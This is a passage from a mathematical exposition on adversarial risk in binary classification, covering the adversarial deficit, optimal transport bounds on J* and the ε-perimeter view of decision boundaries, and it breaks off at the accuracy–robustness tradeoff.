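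These theorems do not apply directly to TRADES, which uses a different penalty. In the counterexample, with the hinge loss and λ = 1, the TRADES objective is slightly above 2 for the misleading scores and 1 for a constant score of −1, so the objective ranks the two correctly. This example does not prove the general case, and the comparison of three classifiers above shows that a penalty without labels can favour constant classifiers too much.

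The counterexample is also extreme, since the classes are identical and the attacker can move inputs anywhere. Frank showed that if the data have a density, a convex loss that is consistent without an attacker is also adversarially consistent for their distribution exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is "unique up to degeneracy". This means that for any two adversarial Bayes classifiers A₁ and A₂, every set that contains their intersection and lies within their union is also an adversarial Bayes classifier. The two can therefore differ only where the choice of label doesn't affect J.

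For two equally common normal classes with the same spread, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique exactly when the budget is less than half the distance between the means. At larger budgets, labelling everything −1 and labelling everything +1 are both optimal, but most classifiers that use both labels are not. If the classes share a mean and have different spreads, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique for every budget. For some other distributions, it is not unique at any positive budget, even though the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique. Frank leaves open which well-behaved distributions have a unique adversarial Bayes classifier.

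### Bounds on the distance from the lowest adversarial risk

Consistency guarantees that J eventually reaches its minimum, J*, but not how quickly. In the 2025 paper, Frank bounds J(f) − J* by the excess adversarial surrogate risk, which is the amount by which the surrogate risk exceeds its minimum. There are three cases.

If J* is zero, as when the classes are more than 2ε apart, J(f) is at most the adversarial surrogate risk divided by ℓ(0). For the hinge loss, J(f) is then at most the training objective.

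The second case depends on the data as they look after an optimal attack, one that leaves even the best classifier with as many errors as possible. Suppose that at every point of the attacked data, the share of +1 labels differs from 1/2 by at least α. Then

J(f) − J* ≤ 2.62 / ( ℓ(0) − c ) × excess adversarial surrogate risk,

where 2.62 stands for (3 + √5)/2 and c is the lowest average loss at a point where the label shares are ½ − α and ½ + α. In one of Frank's examples, the inputs lie in two intervals separated by a gap of at least 2ε. The label is +1 with probability 1/4 in the left interval and 3/4 in the right one. The attacker gains nothing by moving inputs, so α is 1/4. For the hinge loss c is then 0.5 and the factor is about 5.2, so training to within 0.01 of the lowest surrogate risk brings J to within 5.2 points of J*.

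For an adversarially consistent loss, the same bound holds with α = 0 for every distribution. The factor in this bound is probably larger than necessary. For the ρ-margin loss it is again about 5.2, but an earlier result that Frank cites has a factor of 1.

The third case covers convex losses when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy but some attacked points have label shares arbitrarily close to 50:50. The bound is then a curve instead of a straight line, and it weakens as more of the attacked data come close to an even split. For two normal classes it becomes useless as the budget approaches half the distance between the means, which is also where consistency fails. Even if every point of the original data has a clear majority label, the attacked points may not, and it is not known which conditions on the original data would guarantee that they do.

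Frank bounds J − J*, while Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues bounds J − R*. These differ by J* − R*, the unavoidable increase in error from having an attacker. For the two normal classes with a 75:25 split, the values are as follows.

| Classifier | J − R (the deficit) | J − R* (TRADES) | J − J* (Frank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 above 0.549 (Bayes) | 11.3 | 11.3 | 1.8 |
| Label 1 above 1.099 (adversarial Bayes) | 7.4 | 9.6 | 0 |
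| Label 0 for everything | 0 | 12.3 | 2.7 |

All values are in percentage points. The last two columns rank the classifiers identically because each subtracts a constant from J. But J − R* cannot fall below 9.6 here, so a large value might reflect either a poor classifier or a hard problem. J − J* is zero for the best classifier, so it measures only the improvement still possible through better training. The deficit ranks the classifiers differently because it subtracts each one's own natural risk. The constant classifier has a deficit of zero because it has no decision boundary, so an attacker cannot add errors.

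## What the split charges to the attacker

Morris and Murray introduce the deficit as "the risk attributed to the adversary's attack". This is a causal claim, and the algebra behind the split does not prove it, because a difference between two risks can have more than one cause.

### The argument for attribution

J(A) and R(A) describe the same classifier on the same distribution of inputs and labels, except that in J(A) an attacker moves the inputs. The attacker never corrects an error, because a misclassified input can stay where it is. J(A) − R(A) is therefore the probability that the classifier gets an input right without the attack and wrong under it. None of these errors would have happened without the attack, so by a common test of causation, the attack caused them.

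Because of the third premise, that the attacker knows the true labels, the deficit counts only the inputs harmed. In the earlier example of two normal classes with a 75:25 split, the attacker can change the Bayes classifier's label for 18.2% of all inputs. An attacker who did not know the true labels, and pushed all of these inputs across the boundary, would make the label wrong for 11.3% of all inputs and correct it for 6.9%, so the error would rise by only 4.4 percentage points. The attacker in the definition leaves the 6.9% alone, so the deficit is 11.3%.

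For a classifier already in use, the argument is sound. If the operator shut the attacker out completely, for example by accepting images only from a sealed camera, the error would fall by exactly D(A). If the attacker reached a random tenth of the inputs, the attack would add a tenth of D(A) to the error. An attacker who overlooks some harmful points adds less, so D(A) is the most an attacker with this budget can add.

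But the attack is only one of two causes. The other is the choice of threshold, which is why the same attacker adds 3.9 points more to the error of the Bayes classifier than to that of the adversarial Bayes classifier. The argument holds the classifier fixed, so it does not apply to the choice of threshold.

### The cost of defending

An operator who expects an attack will often replace the classifier that works best on unattacked data. One such defence moves the threshold from 0.549 to 1.099, which causes more errors on ordinary inputs. The split counts these errors as natural risk, even though the operator accepts them only because of the expected attack.

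Rearranging the decomposition behind the TRADES bound separates out this cost:

J(A) = R* + (R(A) − R*) + D(A).

The middle term is this classifier's natural error above the Bayes risk R*. For the threshold at 1.099, the terms are 12.70%, 2.12% and 7.43%, which add up to an adversarial risk of 22.25%. Without an attacker, the operator would have used the Bayes classifier and had an error of 12.70%. The attacker's presence therefore raises the error by 9.55 points. The deficit includes 7.43 of these points, and the other 2.12 are natural error added by the defence.

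Three differences can each pass for "the cost of the attack":

- J(A) − R(A), the deficit, keeps the classifier and removes the attacker.
- J(A) − R* compares this classifier under attack with the best classifier for unattacked data.
- J* − R*, where J* is the lowest adversarial risk of any classifier, compares the best possible results with and without an attacker.

At the threshold of 1.099, the last two quantities are both 9.55 points because this classifier achieves J*. J(A) − R* is larger for a worse classifier.

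Published comparisons often mix these measures. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* cites one CIFAR-10 result with 71% accuracy under attack, at a budget of 8/255 per pixel, and another with over 99% accuracy and no attacker. The gap of at least 28 points estimates J(A) − R* for the first network if we use the second network's error as an estimate of R*. It is not the deficit of either network, because calculating that would require the first network's accuracy without an attack or the second's under attack.

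J* − R* is at least the deficit of an adversarial Bayes classifier, because the middle term of the identity cannot be negative. Pydi (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, uses the same step to derive a lower bound on the damage from an attack for other loss functions. J* − R* is also at most the deficit of any Bayes classifier, because that classifier's adversarial risk is R* plus its deficit, and the optimal adversarial risk J* cannot be higher. In the example, the lower bound is 7.43 points, J* − R* is 9.55 and the upper bound is 11.32.

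The objection is right that the deficit leaves out some of the risk an attacker causes, but it would also be wrong to attribute the whole middle term to the attacker. A trained network's natural risk exceeds R* for many reasons, such as too little data or an unsuitable architecture, and most are unrelated to attacks. The middle term is due entirely to defending only when the classifier is an adversarial Bayes classifier. The deficit is still the right measure of how much risk an attack adds to a classifier in use, which is also how much the risk would fall if the operator blocked the attack. The risk would fall further if the operator could then switch back to the Bayes classifier.

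### The lowest adversarial risk as a matching problem

Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, gives J* without reference to any classifier, so calculating J* doesn't require a search through all possible classifiers. This method builds on the pairing argument from the background section.

Suppose the two classes are equally common. Pair each class-0 input with a class-1 input so that the pairs use up both classes. A pair costs 0 if its members are at most 2ε apart, and 1 if they are farther apart. By the pairing argument, at least half of the inputs in zero-cost pairs must be errors under attack. The strongest bound comes from the pairing with the smallest share of costly pairs. Calling that share C, the result is

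J* = ½ (1 − C).

The pairs show only that J* cannot be lower than this value. The harder half of the proof is showing that some classifiers have a risk as close to it as desired. Pydi derives this from a 1965 theorem by Volker Strassen. At ε = 0, only pairs at the same point add nothing to C. C is then the total variation distance, a standard measure of how little two distributions overlap, and the formula gives R*.

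The pairing can be worked out for two equally common normal classes with means −1 and +1, standard deviation 1 and a budget ε of 0.5. Pydi shifts the class-1 curve left by 2ε = 1, which centres it at 0, where it shares 61.7% of its area with the class-0 curve. Each class-0 input in the shared area is paired with a class-1 input exactly 1 to its right, at a transport cost of 0, and each remaining pair has a transport cost of 1. J* is therefore half of 61.7%, or 30.9%. Without the shift, the curves share 31.7% of their area, so R* is 15.9%. The attacker therefore adds 15.0 points of error. A threshold at 0 is best both with and without the attacker, so defending adds no error here and the deficit is also 15.0 points.

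If one class is more common, some of its inputs remain unpaired. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* extends the formula to this case. J* is then the rarer class's share of the data multiplied by the largest fraction of that class that can be paired within 2ε. In the 75:25 example, 50.8% of class-1 inputs can be paired with a class-0 input at the same point, and 89.0% with one within a distance of 1. Class 1 is a quarter of the data, so these fractions again give 12.7% for R* and 22.3% for J*.

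The same paper proves that the attacker can move every input by at most ε in a way that leaves even the best classifier for the moved data, chosen with full knowledge of the attack, with an error of J*. In the example, the attacker does this by pushing each class 0.5 towards the other. J* − R* is therefore the amount by which an attacker can raise the minimum Bayes risk of the data. This increase can be attributed to the attacker in a stronger sense than the deficit can, because it does not depend on the choice of classifier.

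J* is hard to estimate for real data. Pydi calculated it for samples from pairs of classes in four image datasets. For two classes of CIFAR-10 it stayed at zero for budgets as high as 40/255 per pixel, five times the budget in the comparison above, because the sampled images are too far apart for the attacker to bring many of them together. Pydi cautions that J* for the true distribution may well be above zero at such budgets. When he replaced each image with a cloud of random variations on it, the lower bound on J* at a straight-line budget of 3 rose from zero to 25% for the widest clouds he describes, whose standard deviation was half the average distance between images of the two classes. Estimating a deficit requires no assumption about the distribution, only a classifier, labelled test data and a strong attack.

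### Low deficits in poor classifiers

A classifier that makes fewer correct predictions leaves an attacker fewer to turn into errors, and the constant classifier, with its deficit of zero, is the extreme case. In the 75:25 example, moving the threshold from 1.099 to 2 reduces the deficit from 7.4% to 2.7% but raises the adversarial risk from 22.3% to 23.8%. Anyone who chose the threshold only to minimize the deficit would keep raising it.

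This means the deficit cannot be used to rank classifiers in general. The attribution argument still holds, because an attack adds no errors to a constant classifier. The deficit does rank classifiers correctly when they have the same natural risk, because the difference between their deficits then equals the difference between their adversarial risks.

That use matters most where natural risk gives no guidance. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* describes inputs with d coordinates, of which only the first k carry information and the rest are always zero. A linear classifier's weights on the zero coordinates don't affect its predictions for such data, so classifiers that differ only in these weights have the same natural risk. Ordinary training by gradient descent leaves these weights at their random starting values, because a coordinate that is always zero contributes nothing to the gradient.

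An attacker, however, can change the unused coordinates. The paper proves that if the classes are far enough apart, an attacker with a large enough budget per coordinate can, with high probability, change the label of at least 95% of the inputs. This budget is proportional to 1/√(d − k), so when many coordinates are unused, a tiny change to each is enough. Setting the unused weights to zero would prevent this attack without affecting accuracy on ordinary data, so only a measure of error under attack gives a reason to do it.

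### Optimal classifiers with different deficits

Several classifiers may tie for best under attack but have different deficits, so calculating the deficit of the best one does not always avoid an arbitrary choice of classifier.

*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* gives an example in which the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1. A quarter of the inputs to the left of 0 and three quarters of those to the right belong to class 1. The Bayes classifier cuts at 0. For any budget ε up to 1/3, every cut between −ε and ε gives an adversarial Bayes classifier. With a budget of 0.2, three of these classifiers compare as follows.

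| Label 1 above | Natural risk R | Deficit D | Adversarial risk J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 15.0% | 40.0% |
| 0.1 | 27.5% | 12.5% | 40.0% |
| 0.2 | 30.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% |

With the cut at 0, the attacker can reach a strip of width 0.2 on each side. Each strip holds 10% of the inputs, and the classifier is right about three quarters of them, so each strip contributes 7.5 points to the deficit. With the cut at 0.2, the strips run from 0 to 0.2 and from 0.2 to 0.4. The right-hand strip still contributes 7.5 points, but the left-hand strip contributes 2.5, because the classifier now gives it label 0, which is right for only a quarter of its inputs. The deficit therefore falls by 5 points. The natural risk rises by 5 points, because the classifier used to be right about three quarters of the left-hand strip, so the sum of the deficit and the natural risk is unchanged.

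At a budget of exactly 1/3, the constant classifiers also become optimal. Every adversarial Bayes classifier then has an adversarial risk of 50%, but the deficit is 25% for the cut at 0 and zero for the constant classifiers.

Even uniqueness up to degeneracy does not guarantee a unique split. In another of the paper's examples, class 0 occupies the interval from −0.25 to 0.25 and makes up 10% of the data, while class 1 occupies the rest of the range from −1 to 1. With a budget of 0.15, giving label 1 to everything gives a natural risk of 10% and no deficit. Giving label 0 to the inputs between −0.1 and 0.1 lowers the natural risk to 6%, but the attacker can push all the newly correct inputs out of that interval, so the deficit is 4%. Both classifiers have an adversarial risk of 10%. The stated densities give a difference in natural risk of 4 points, but the paper's formula gives 16, which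 cannot be right because class 0 makes up only 10% of the data.

Optimal classifiers for the same dataset and budget can therefore have different deficits. The dataset and budget do determine J* − R*, which is 15 points throughout the table. Each classifier still has a definite deficit, and the attribution argument applies to each row separately. Among classifiers with equal adversarial risk, the one with the *largest* deficit is preferable, because it has the lowest natural risk and there may be no attack.

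### Attacks that change the right answer

Adversarial risk compares the classifier's output for the altered input with the label of the original. Suppose an attacker alters a handwritten 3 until people read it as an 8. A classifier that outputs 8 has arguably made no mistake, but its answer still adds to the deficit. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* raises this objection and reproduces images whose true label changes when an attacker alters 4.5% of the pixels.

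The paper's remedy is a base classifier g that provides the right answer at every point. For images, g could be human vision. Moving an input from x to x′, within the budget, counts as an attack on a classifier f only if

f(x) = g(x), g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x).

The redefined adversarial risk is the probability that such an x′ exists for an input. Despite its name, it corresponds to the deficit rather than J, because it excludes inputs that f misclassifies without an attack. Dropping the second condition and replacing g(x) with the true label y turns it into the deficit.

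If f is identical to g, no move can meet both of the last two conditions, so the redefined risk is zero. When the Bayes classifier is the base, it therefore has both the lowest natural risk and the lowest redefined risk, so defending need not raise the natural risk.

The example in the table shows how far the two measures can differ. With the cut at 0 as the base classifier and a budget of 0.2 as before, the classifier that also cuts at 0 has a deficit of 15% but a redefined risk of zero, because any move that changes its label also changes the base classifier's label.

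For the cut at 0.2, both measures are 10%, but they count partly different inputs. The redefined risk counts every input between 0.2 and 0.4, because the attacker can move these inputs to the strip between 0 and 0.2, where the base gives label 1 and the classifier gives label 0. A quarter of these inputs, or 2.5% of all inputs, belong to class 0, so the classifier gets them wrong even without an attack. The deficit omits them and instead counts the 2.5% of all inputs that belong to class 0 and lie between 0 and 0.2.

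The redefined risk is also sensitive to small disagreements with the base. A classifier that cuts at 0.001 differs from the base on 0.05% of the inputs. But the attacker can move any input from the next 0.2 units into that region, so the redefined risk rises from zero to 10%, while the deficit barely changes.

Another option is to judge the moved input by its own true label, assuming each point has exactly one. Pydi lists this under the names "exact-in-the-ball risk" and "error-region risk". For the 3 that became an 8, this measure counts an output of 3 as the error, while adversarial risk counts an output of 8. The redefinition in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* does not count the move.

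Which measure is appropriate depends on what the labels record. Spam is still spam after its sender rewords it, and a person in disguise is still the same person. The original label in such cases stays correct however far the attacker moves the input, so the deficit is appropriate. If the label describes what is visible in a picture, the deficit is appropriate only when the budget is small enough to leave the right answer unchanged. When every input's label is certain and no input lies within ε of a point with a different label, the deficit equals the redefined risk with the true labels as the base.

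Whether image datasets meet this condition is partly an open question. User studies cited in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* suggest that CIFAR-10 does not meet it at a budget of 0.1 per pixel, which is larger than researchers typically use. The paper leaves open whether CIFAR-10 meets it at the usual budgets.

The redefinition also has a practical drawback, because it requires the base classifier's answer at every point the attacker might try. If the base is human vision, people would have to look at all the altered images. The paper suggests substituting a large pre-trained network, but this would introduce that network's own errors. The deficit needs only the label each test input already has.

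The objection does not refute the causal claim, because the attacker does cause every mismatch with the original labels that the deficit counts. But it does undermine the inference that a classifier with a large deficit is defective. With the cut at 0 in the table, the attacker causes 15 points of error, yet no other classifier would have a lower adversarial risk.

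## The deficit as a perimeter of the decision boundary

When the budget ε is the attacker's only limit, every input that counts towards the deficit lies within ε of the decision boundary. The deficit therefore depends on how long the boundary is and how many inputs lie close to it. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021) showed in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* that the deficit is exactly ε times a weighted perimeter of A.

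### Dilation and erosion

For example, A might be a disc with a radius of 3 cm, with ε equal to 0.5 cm. The dilation of A, written A^ε, contains every point closer than ε to A, so here it is a disc with a radius of 3.5 cm. The erosion of A, written A^(−ε), contains the points of A that are at least ε from the outside, so here it is a disc with a radius of 2.5 cm. This gives a ring on each side of A's boundary. The attacker can push any input in the outer ring into A and any input in the inner ring out of it.

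The rings have areas of 10.2 and 8.6 square centimetres. Dividing their total area by their combined width of 1 cm gives 18.8 cm, the circumference of the original disc. For other shapes with a smooth outline, the result is approximate, but it approaches the true length as ε shrinks. Mathematicians call this limit the Minkowski content, and it also works for surfaces in higher dimensions.

Irregular shapes change more, because dilation fills any gap in A narrower than 2ε and erosion removes any spike narrower than 2ε. The attacker can push every input in such a spike out of A, since each is less than ε from the edge.

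### The ε-perimeter

Under attack, a class-0 input is an error if it lies in the dilation of A, and a class-1 input is an error if it lies in the dilation of the complement. Morris and colleagues write the adversarial risk in this form:

J(A) = w0 ρ0(A^ε) + w1 ρ1((Aᶜ)^ε).

Subtracting the natural risk leaves the two rings:

D(A) = w0 ρ0(A^ε without A) + w1 ρ1(A without A^(−ε)).

The ε-perimeter of Bungert and colleagues is this quantity divided by ε, so that

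J(A) = R(A) + ε Per_ε(A).

Adversarial training therefore minimizes natural risk plus a penalty on the boundary. The penalty is high where the boundary runs through dense data and zero where it runs through empty space. In the example with two normal classes, a 75:25 split and a budget of 0.5, moving the threshold from 0.549 to 1.099 lowers the ε-perimeter from 0.226 to 0.149. The boundary is a single point in both cases, so the perimeter falls only because the data are sparser around the new threshold.

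A similar problem in image processing is to clean up a noisy black-and-white picture by finding a shape that matches the picture but has a short outline. Bungert and colleagues point out that adversarial training takes the same form when the two classes do not overlap. In the image problem, the user can change the weight on the outline without changing how its length is measured, whereas in adversarial training the budget ε sets both the weight of the penalty and the width of the rings.

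Unlike an ordinary perimeter, the ε-perimeter can also differ between a set and its complement, as the deficit can. At the threshold of 0.549, the ε-perimeter is 0.226 for A and 0.138 for Aᶜ.

It does share an important property with ordinary perimeters, called submodularity:

Per_ε(A ∪ B) + Per_ε(A ∩ B) ≤ Per_ε(A) + Per_ε(B).

The reason is easiest to see for J. The attacker can move a class-0 input into A ∪ B only if it can move the input into A or B, and into A ∩ B only if it can move the input into each of them. Each class-0 input therefore adds at least as much to J(A) + J(B) as to J(A ∪ B) + J(A ∩ B). The same holds for class-1 inputs and the complements. The total natural risk is the same on both sides, so subtracting it gives the inequality for the perimeter. The inequality for J also implies that the union and intersection of two adversarial Bayes classifiers are adversarial Bayes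 classifiers, since neither can have a risk below J*.

Submodularity also leads to a convex version of the problem, in which a score u(x) between 0 and 1 replaces the set A. Each threshold t gives a classifier that assigns label 1 to inputs with a score of at least t. Bungert and colleagues average the ε-perimeters of these classifiers over all thresholds and call the result the total variation of u. The expected value of |u(x) − y|, plus ε times this total variation, is a convex function of u, and its minimum equals J*. Thresholding a solution at almost every t gives an adversarial Bayes classifier.

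This is compatible with the earlier result that no convex loss of the margin is adversarially consistent. In the counterexample to consistency, the score was 1/n at one point and −1/n everywhere else. Those scores give a bad classifier only for thresholds between −1/n and 1/n, a range that includes the usual threshold of zero.

### Small budgets

For a small budget, the rings are so thin that the density of the data hardly changes across them. If the densities are continuous and the boundary is smooth, the deficit is then approximately

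D(A) ≈ ε × ∫ ( w0ρ0(x) + w1ρ1(x) ) dS(x),

where the integral runs over the decision boundary and dS is a small piece of its length or area. The weight is the total density of inputs, whatever their class. On a line, the integral is just the sum of the total densities at the boundary points.

At the Bayes threshold of 0.549, the weighted density of each class is 0.0901, so the total is 0.1802. With a budget of 0.1, the estimated deficit is 0.0180, and the exact value is 0.0189.

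| Budget ε | Estimated deficit | Exact deficit | ε-perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.180% | 0.181% | 0.181 |
| 0.1 | 1.80% | 1.89% | 0.189 |
| 0.5 | 9.01% | 11.32% | 0.226 |
| 1 | 18.02% | 26.87% | 0.269 |

The estimate is too low because each class becomes denser away from the threshold on the side where the classifier labels it correctly. The same density pattern makes the estimate too high for the opposite classifier, Aᶜ. With a budget of 0.1, the deficit of Aᶜ is 1.71%, so the difference between a classifier and its complement decreases as the budget shrinks.

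This estimate assumes a fixed classifier. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (Bungert and Stinson, 2022) proves a limit that still holds when the classifier changes with the budget, as it does in adversarial training. The limit perimeter of A is the lowest value that Per_ε can approach along any sequence of sets that converges to A as ε goes to zero. For continuous densities, it equals the integral above. The theorem requires a bounded region in which the total density stays above some positive value, so it covers the two normal classes only if their tails are cut off.

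The theorem also allows densities that jump, for which the limit can be lower than the perimeter of A. In the earlier example, class 0 fills the interval from 0 to 1, class 1 fills the interval from 1 to 2, and the classes are equally common. A cut at 1 has a deficit of ε, so its ε-perimeter is 1 for every budget up to 1. Moving the cut to 1 + ε halves the deficit, because the attacker can no longer push any class-0 input across it. The moved cut converges to 1 as ε goes to zero, so the limit perimeter of the cut at 1 is ½.

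At a jump, the weight in the limit is the smallest of three values:

- the total density just inside A
- the total density just outside A
- the class-0 density just outside plus the class-1 density just inside

In the example, these values are ½, ½ and 1. The last is how much the attacker can exploit if the cut stays where it is, and the first two are how much remains exploitable after the cut shifts slightly.

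The shift by ε reduces the deficit by ε/2 but turns ε/2 of class-1 inputs into natural errors, so J stays the same, and a larger shift increases it. These figures from Bungert and Stinson do not support their claim that adversarial training reduces J by making such a shift. The limit perimeter describes D well here, but it leaves out the natural errors that a shift can add.

### A single relabelled point

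The ε-perimeter is sensitive to changes that do not affect natural risk. In the earlier example, relabelling the single number −1 raised the deficit from 11.3% to 40.0%.

Bungert and colleagues (2021) remove this sensitivity by treating sets that differ only by a negligible set as the same classifier. They define the perimeter of A as the lowest ε-perimeter among the sets equivalent to A in this sense, and prove that one of these sets always attains it. This is equivalent to replacing the ordinary supremum with the essential supremum, so the relabelled point adds nothing to the perimeter. The lowest achievable adversarial risk, J*, is the same under both definitions, so the choice between them affects only the deficit of a particular classifier.

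"Negligible" needs a careful definition, because sets with zero probability under the data are not always safe to ignore. Suppose the data consist of a class-0 input at −1 and a class-1 input at +1, equally likely, and the budget is 1.5. The attacker can move both inputs to 0, so every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 50%. If all points with zero probability were negligible, the attacker could use only −1 and +1, which are more than 1.5 apart, and a cut at 0 would seem to have no adversarial risk. The definition must therefore use a measure that also covers the space around the data. Ordinary volume works for data with a density. For a finite sample, Bungert and colleagues suggest adding a normal distribution to the distribution of the data.

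The essential supremum still counts small pockets if they have positive volume. Suppose the Bayes classifier in the example gives label 0 to every number between 1.99 and 2.01. Only 0.13% of inputs lie in that pocket, but with a budget of 0.5 the deficit rises by about 6 points. The increase reflects a real weakness, because an attacker who knows the classifier can move nearby inputs into the pocket.

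Such a pocket never helps a classifier withstand attacks. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* proves this for points like those in the pocket, where every ball of radius ε containing the point also contains a point with the other label. Suppose we change such a point's label from 0 to 1. An attacker who can move a class-0 input to that point could already move it to another point with label 1, so no class-0 input becomes newly vulnerable. Class-1 inputs benefit because the attacker has one fewer point with label 0 to move them to. Filling in the pocket therefore never raises J. An optimal classifier does not need such pockets, but a trained network may still have them.

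### The probabilistic attack

A weaker attacker ignores small pockets altogether. Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It begins with a boundary*, study an attack that succeeds at x only if a random point near x gets a different label from x with a probability above p. The random point might come from a uniform distribution over the ball of radius ε. The deficit of this attack is the probabilistic perimeter:

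ProbPer_p(A) = w0 ρ0{ x outside A : P(x′ in A) > p } + w1 ρ1{ x in A : P(x′ outside A) > p },

where x′ is the random point near x. Unlike the ε-perimeter, it is not divided by ε.

With a budget of 0.5 and p = 0.1, the pocket of width 0.02 takes up 2% of the interval around any nearby input. This is less than p, so the pocket adds nothing to the deficit of those inputs. An ordinary boundary, such as a single threshold on a line, still adds to the deficit because more than 10% of the interval around x lies across the threshold when x is closer than 0.4 to it. The deficit at the Bayes threshold is then 8.7%, compared with 11.3% for the worst-case attack.

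In high dimensions, the probabilistic attack is much weaker. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any plane through its centre. For images with 784 pixels and straight-line distance, more than 10% of the ball lies across a flat boundary only if the boundary is within about 0.046ε of the image. The worst-case attacker can cross a boundary about 22 times farther away. A low probabilistic deficit is therefore weak evidence of resistance to a worst-case attack.

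The probabilistic perimeter also corrected a flaw in an earlier method, probabilistically robust learning. That method counted an input as an error only if more than a share p of the points near it got the wrong label, regardless of how the classifier labeled the input itself. Bungert and colleagues illustrate the problem with two data points and a classifier whose decision boundary has a thin spike reaching one of them. The classifier mislabels that point but labels most of the surrounding points correctly, so the method counts no error. Adding the probabilistic perimeter to the natural risk fixes this, because the natural risk counts every misclassified input.

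The probabilistic perimeter lacks some properties of a perimeter. Morris and Murray note that nobody has shown it to be submodular, and in some cases it is not. For example, let p be 0.1 and suppose that nearly all the data are class-0 inputs around one point x. Let A and B be separate sets that each fill 7% of the ball around x without containing x. Neither set alone allows an attack at x, but their union does because it fills 14% of the ball, which is more than p. The union then has a positive deficit, while A, B and their empty intersection have almost none.

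It is also unclear whether a best classifier always exists for this attack. A sequence of classifiers with ever lower risk may mix the two labels more and more finely, so that its limit assigns fractions instead of labels. Bungert and colleagues (2023) prove that a minimizer exists if classifiers may assign such fractions, and that an ordinary classifier attains the minimum if a concave, non-decreasing function Ψ replaces the sharp cutoff at p. For example, with Ψ(t) = min(t/p, 1) and p = 0.1, an input with 5% of its surroundings across the boundary counts as half an error, while the sharp cutoff does not count it at all.

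In their October 2025 revision, Morris and Murray still described the existence of minimizers as unproved for ordinary classifiers and the sharp cutoff. Their results for this attack therefore apply to minimizers only if any exist.

### Removing a region from a classifier

Morris and Murray use the general deficit to cover the worst-case and probabilistic attacks in one proof. The proof compares a classifier A with A∖E, which gives label 0 to every input in a region E and agrees with A elsewhere. It uses the relative deficit D(A; E), the part of A's deficit that comes from inputs in E.

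The attack function must treat the two labels alike, as before, and removing E from A must affect attacks in the expected direction:

- An input outside A that was safe from attack stays safe.
- An input that the attacker could not move out of E becomes safe, now with label 0.
- An input that stays in A remains open to attack if it was open before.
- An input that stays in A becomes open to attack if the attacker can move it into E.

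The worst-case attack meets these conditions because removing points from a set cannot bring the set closer to x. The probabilistic attack meets them because removing points cannot make a random point more likely to land in the set.

Now suppose that label 0 is the better choice throughout E, with w0ρ0 exceeding w1ρ1 by more than δ at every point. Removing E from A changes J in three ways:

- Inputs in A ∩ E change from label 1 to label 0. This lowers the natural risk by at least δ times the volume of A ∩ E, written |A ∩ E|.
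- The part of A's boundary inside E disappears, which saves about D(A; E).
- The edge of E becomes a new boundary wherever it runs through A. This adds at most about D(Eᶜ; A), the deficit of the classifier that gives label 0 exactly on E, counted only for inputs in A.

If A is an adversarial Bayes classifier, removing E cannot lower J, so the savings cannot exceed the cost. Rearranging gives the energy exchange inequality:

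D(A; E) ≤ D(Eᶜ; A) − δ |A ∩ E| + w0 ρ0(S) + w1 ρ1(T).

An optimal classifier can therefore keep label 1 in part of E only if its existing boundary there adds little enough to the deficit compared with the new boundary that removing that label would create. The larger the wrongly labelled volume, the less the existing boundary can add.

The sets S and T correct for the two places where this accounting is approximate. S contains points in E but outside A that the attacker could push into A before the removal and can still push into the rest of A afterwards. D(A; E) counts these points as saved, although they are still open to attack.

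T contains points in A but outside E that become open to attack only after the removal, and from which the attacker could not reach E. For the worst-case attack, T is empty, because a point that is at least ε from E and at least ε from the outside of A is also at least ε from their union. For the probabilistic attack, T may not be empty. If 7% of the surroundings of x lie outside A and another 7% lie in E, then with p = 0.1 neither share is enough for an attack, but after the removal 14% of the surroundings have label 0, which is enough.

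A small example shows how the inequality rules out a classifier. Suppose that, for the two normal classes with a budget of 0.5, A gives label 1 above 1.099 and also on an island between −1.2 and −0.8. Let E be the interval from −2 to 0, where the weighted density of class 0 exceeds that of class 1 by more than 0.12. No part of A lies within 0.5 of the edge of E, so removing E creates no new boundary inside A, and S and T are empty. The island is 0.4 long, so if A were optimal, D(A; E) would have to be below −0.4 × 0.12 = −0.048. D(A; E) is a probability and can't be negative, so A is not optimal. Removing the island lowers the natural risk by 11.3 points and the deficit by 27.4 points.

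The inequality is more useful when A extends into E from outside, so that removing E creates a new boundary. Morris and Murray take E to be a d-dimensional ball of radius R inside a larger region that favours label 0. For the worst-case attack, the deficit along the edge of the ball is at most a constant times R^(d−1)ε. The inequality then bounds the volume of the dilation of A inside the ball by a multiple of ε/δ.

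We can improve this bound by dividing the outer half of the ball into thin shells. The small volume just found is spread across the shells, so at least one of them contains only a small fraction of it, of order ε/R. Applying the inequality to the smaller ball that ends at this shell gives a bound proportional to ε². Repeating the step at half the radius adds another factor of ε, so after d rounds the bound is proportional to ε^(d+1). But if A contained a point near the centre, its dilation would contain a ball of radius ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^d. For small enough ε this exceeds the bound, so A cannot contain any point near the centre.

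This argument is the main step in their proof that optimal classifiers converge to the Bayes classifier as the budget shrinks. It requires ε to be at most R/2^(d+2), so when d is large it applies only to extremely small budgets. For images with 784 pixels, the limit is R/2^786. Morris and colleagues also remove balls from a classifier in their 2026 paper, but they obtain convergence rates whose power of ε does not depend on the dimension.

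## Whether lowering the deficit costs accuracy

Lowering the deficit is easy if accuracy does not matter, because a constant classifier has no deficit. The dispute is over whether a classifier can have both a small deficit and a natural risk close to the minimum, R*. The answer depends on the data, the budget and the family of classifiers available.

### Features that an attacker can reverse

In 2018, Tsipras and co-authors published a well-known example in which lowering the deficit reduces accuracy. In the version that Dobriban and colleagues describe, the label is −1 or +1, and each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with probability q and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small.

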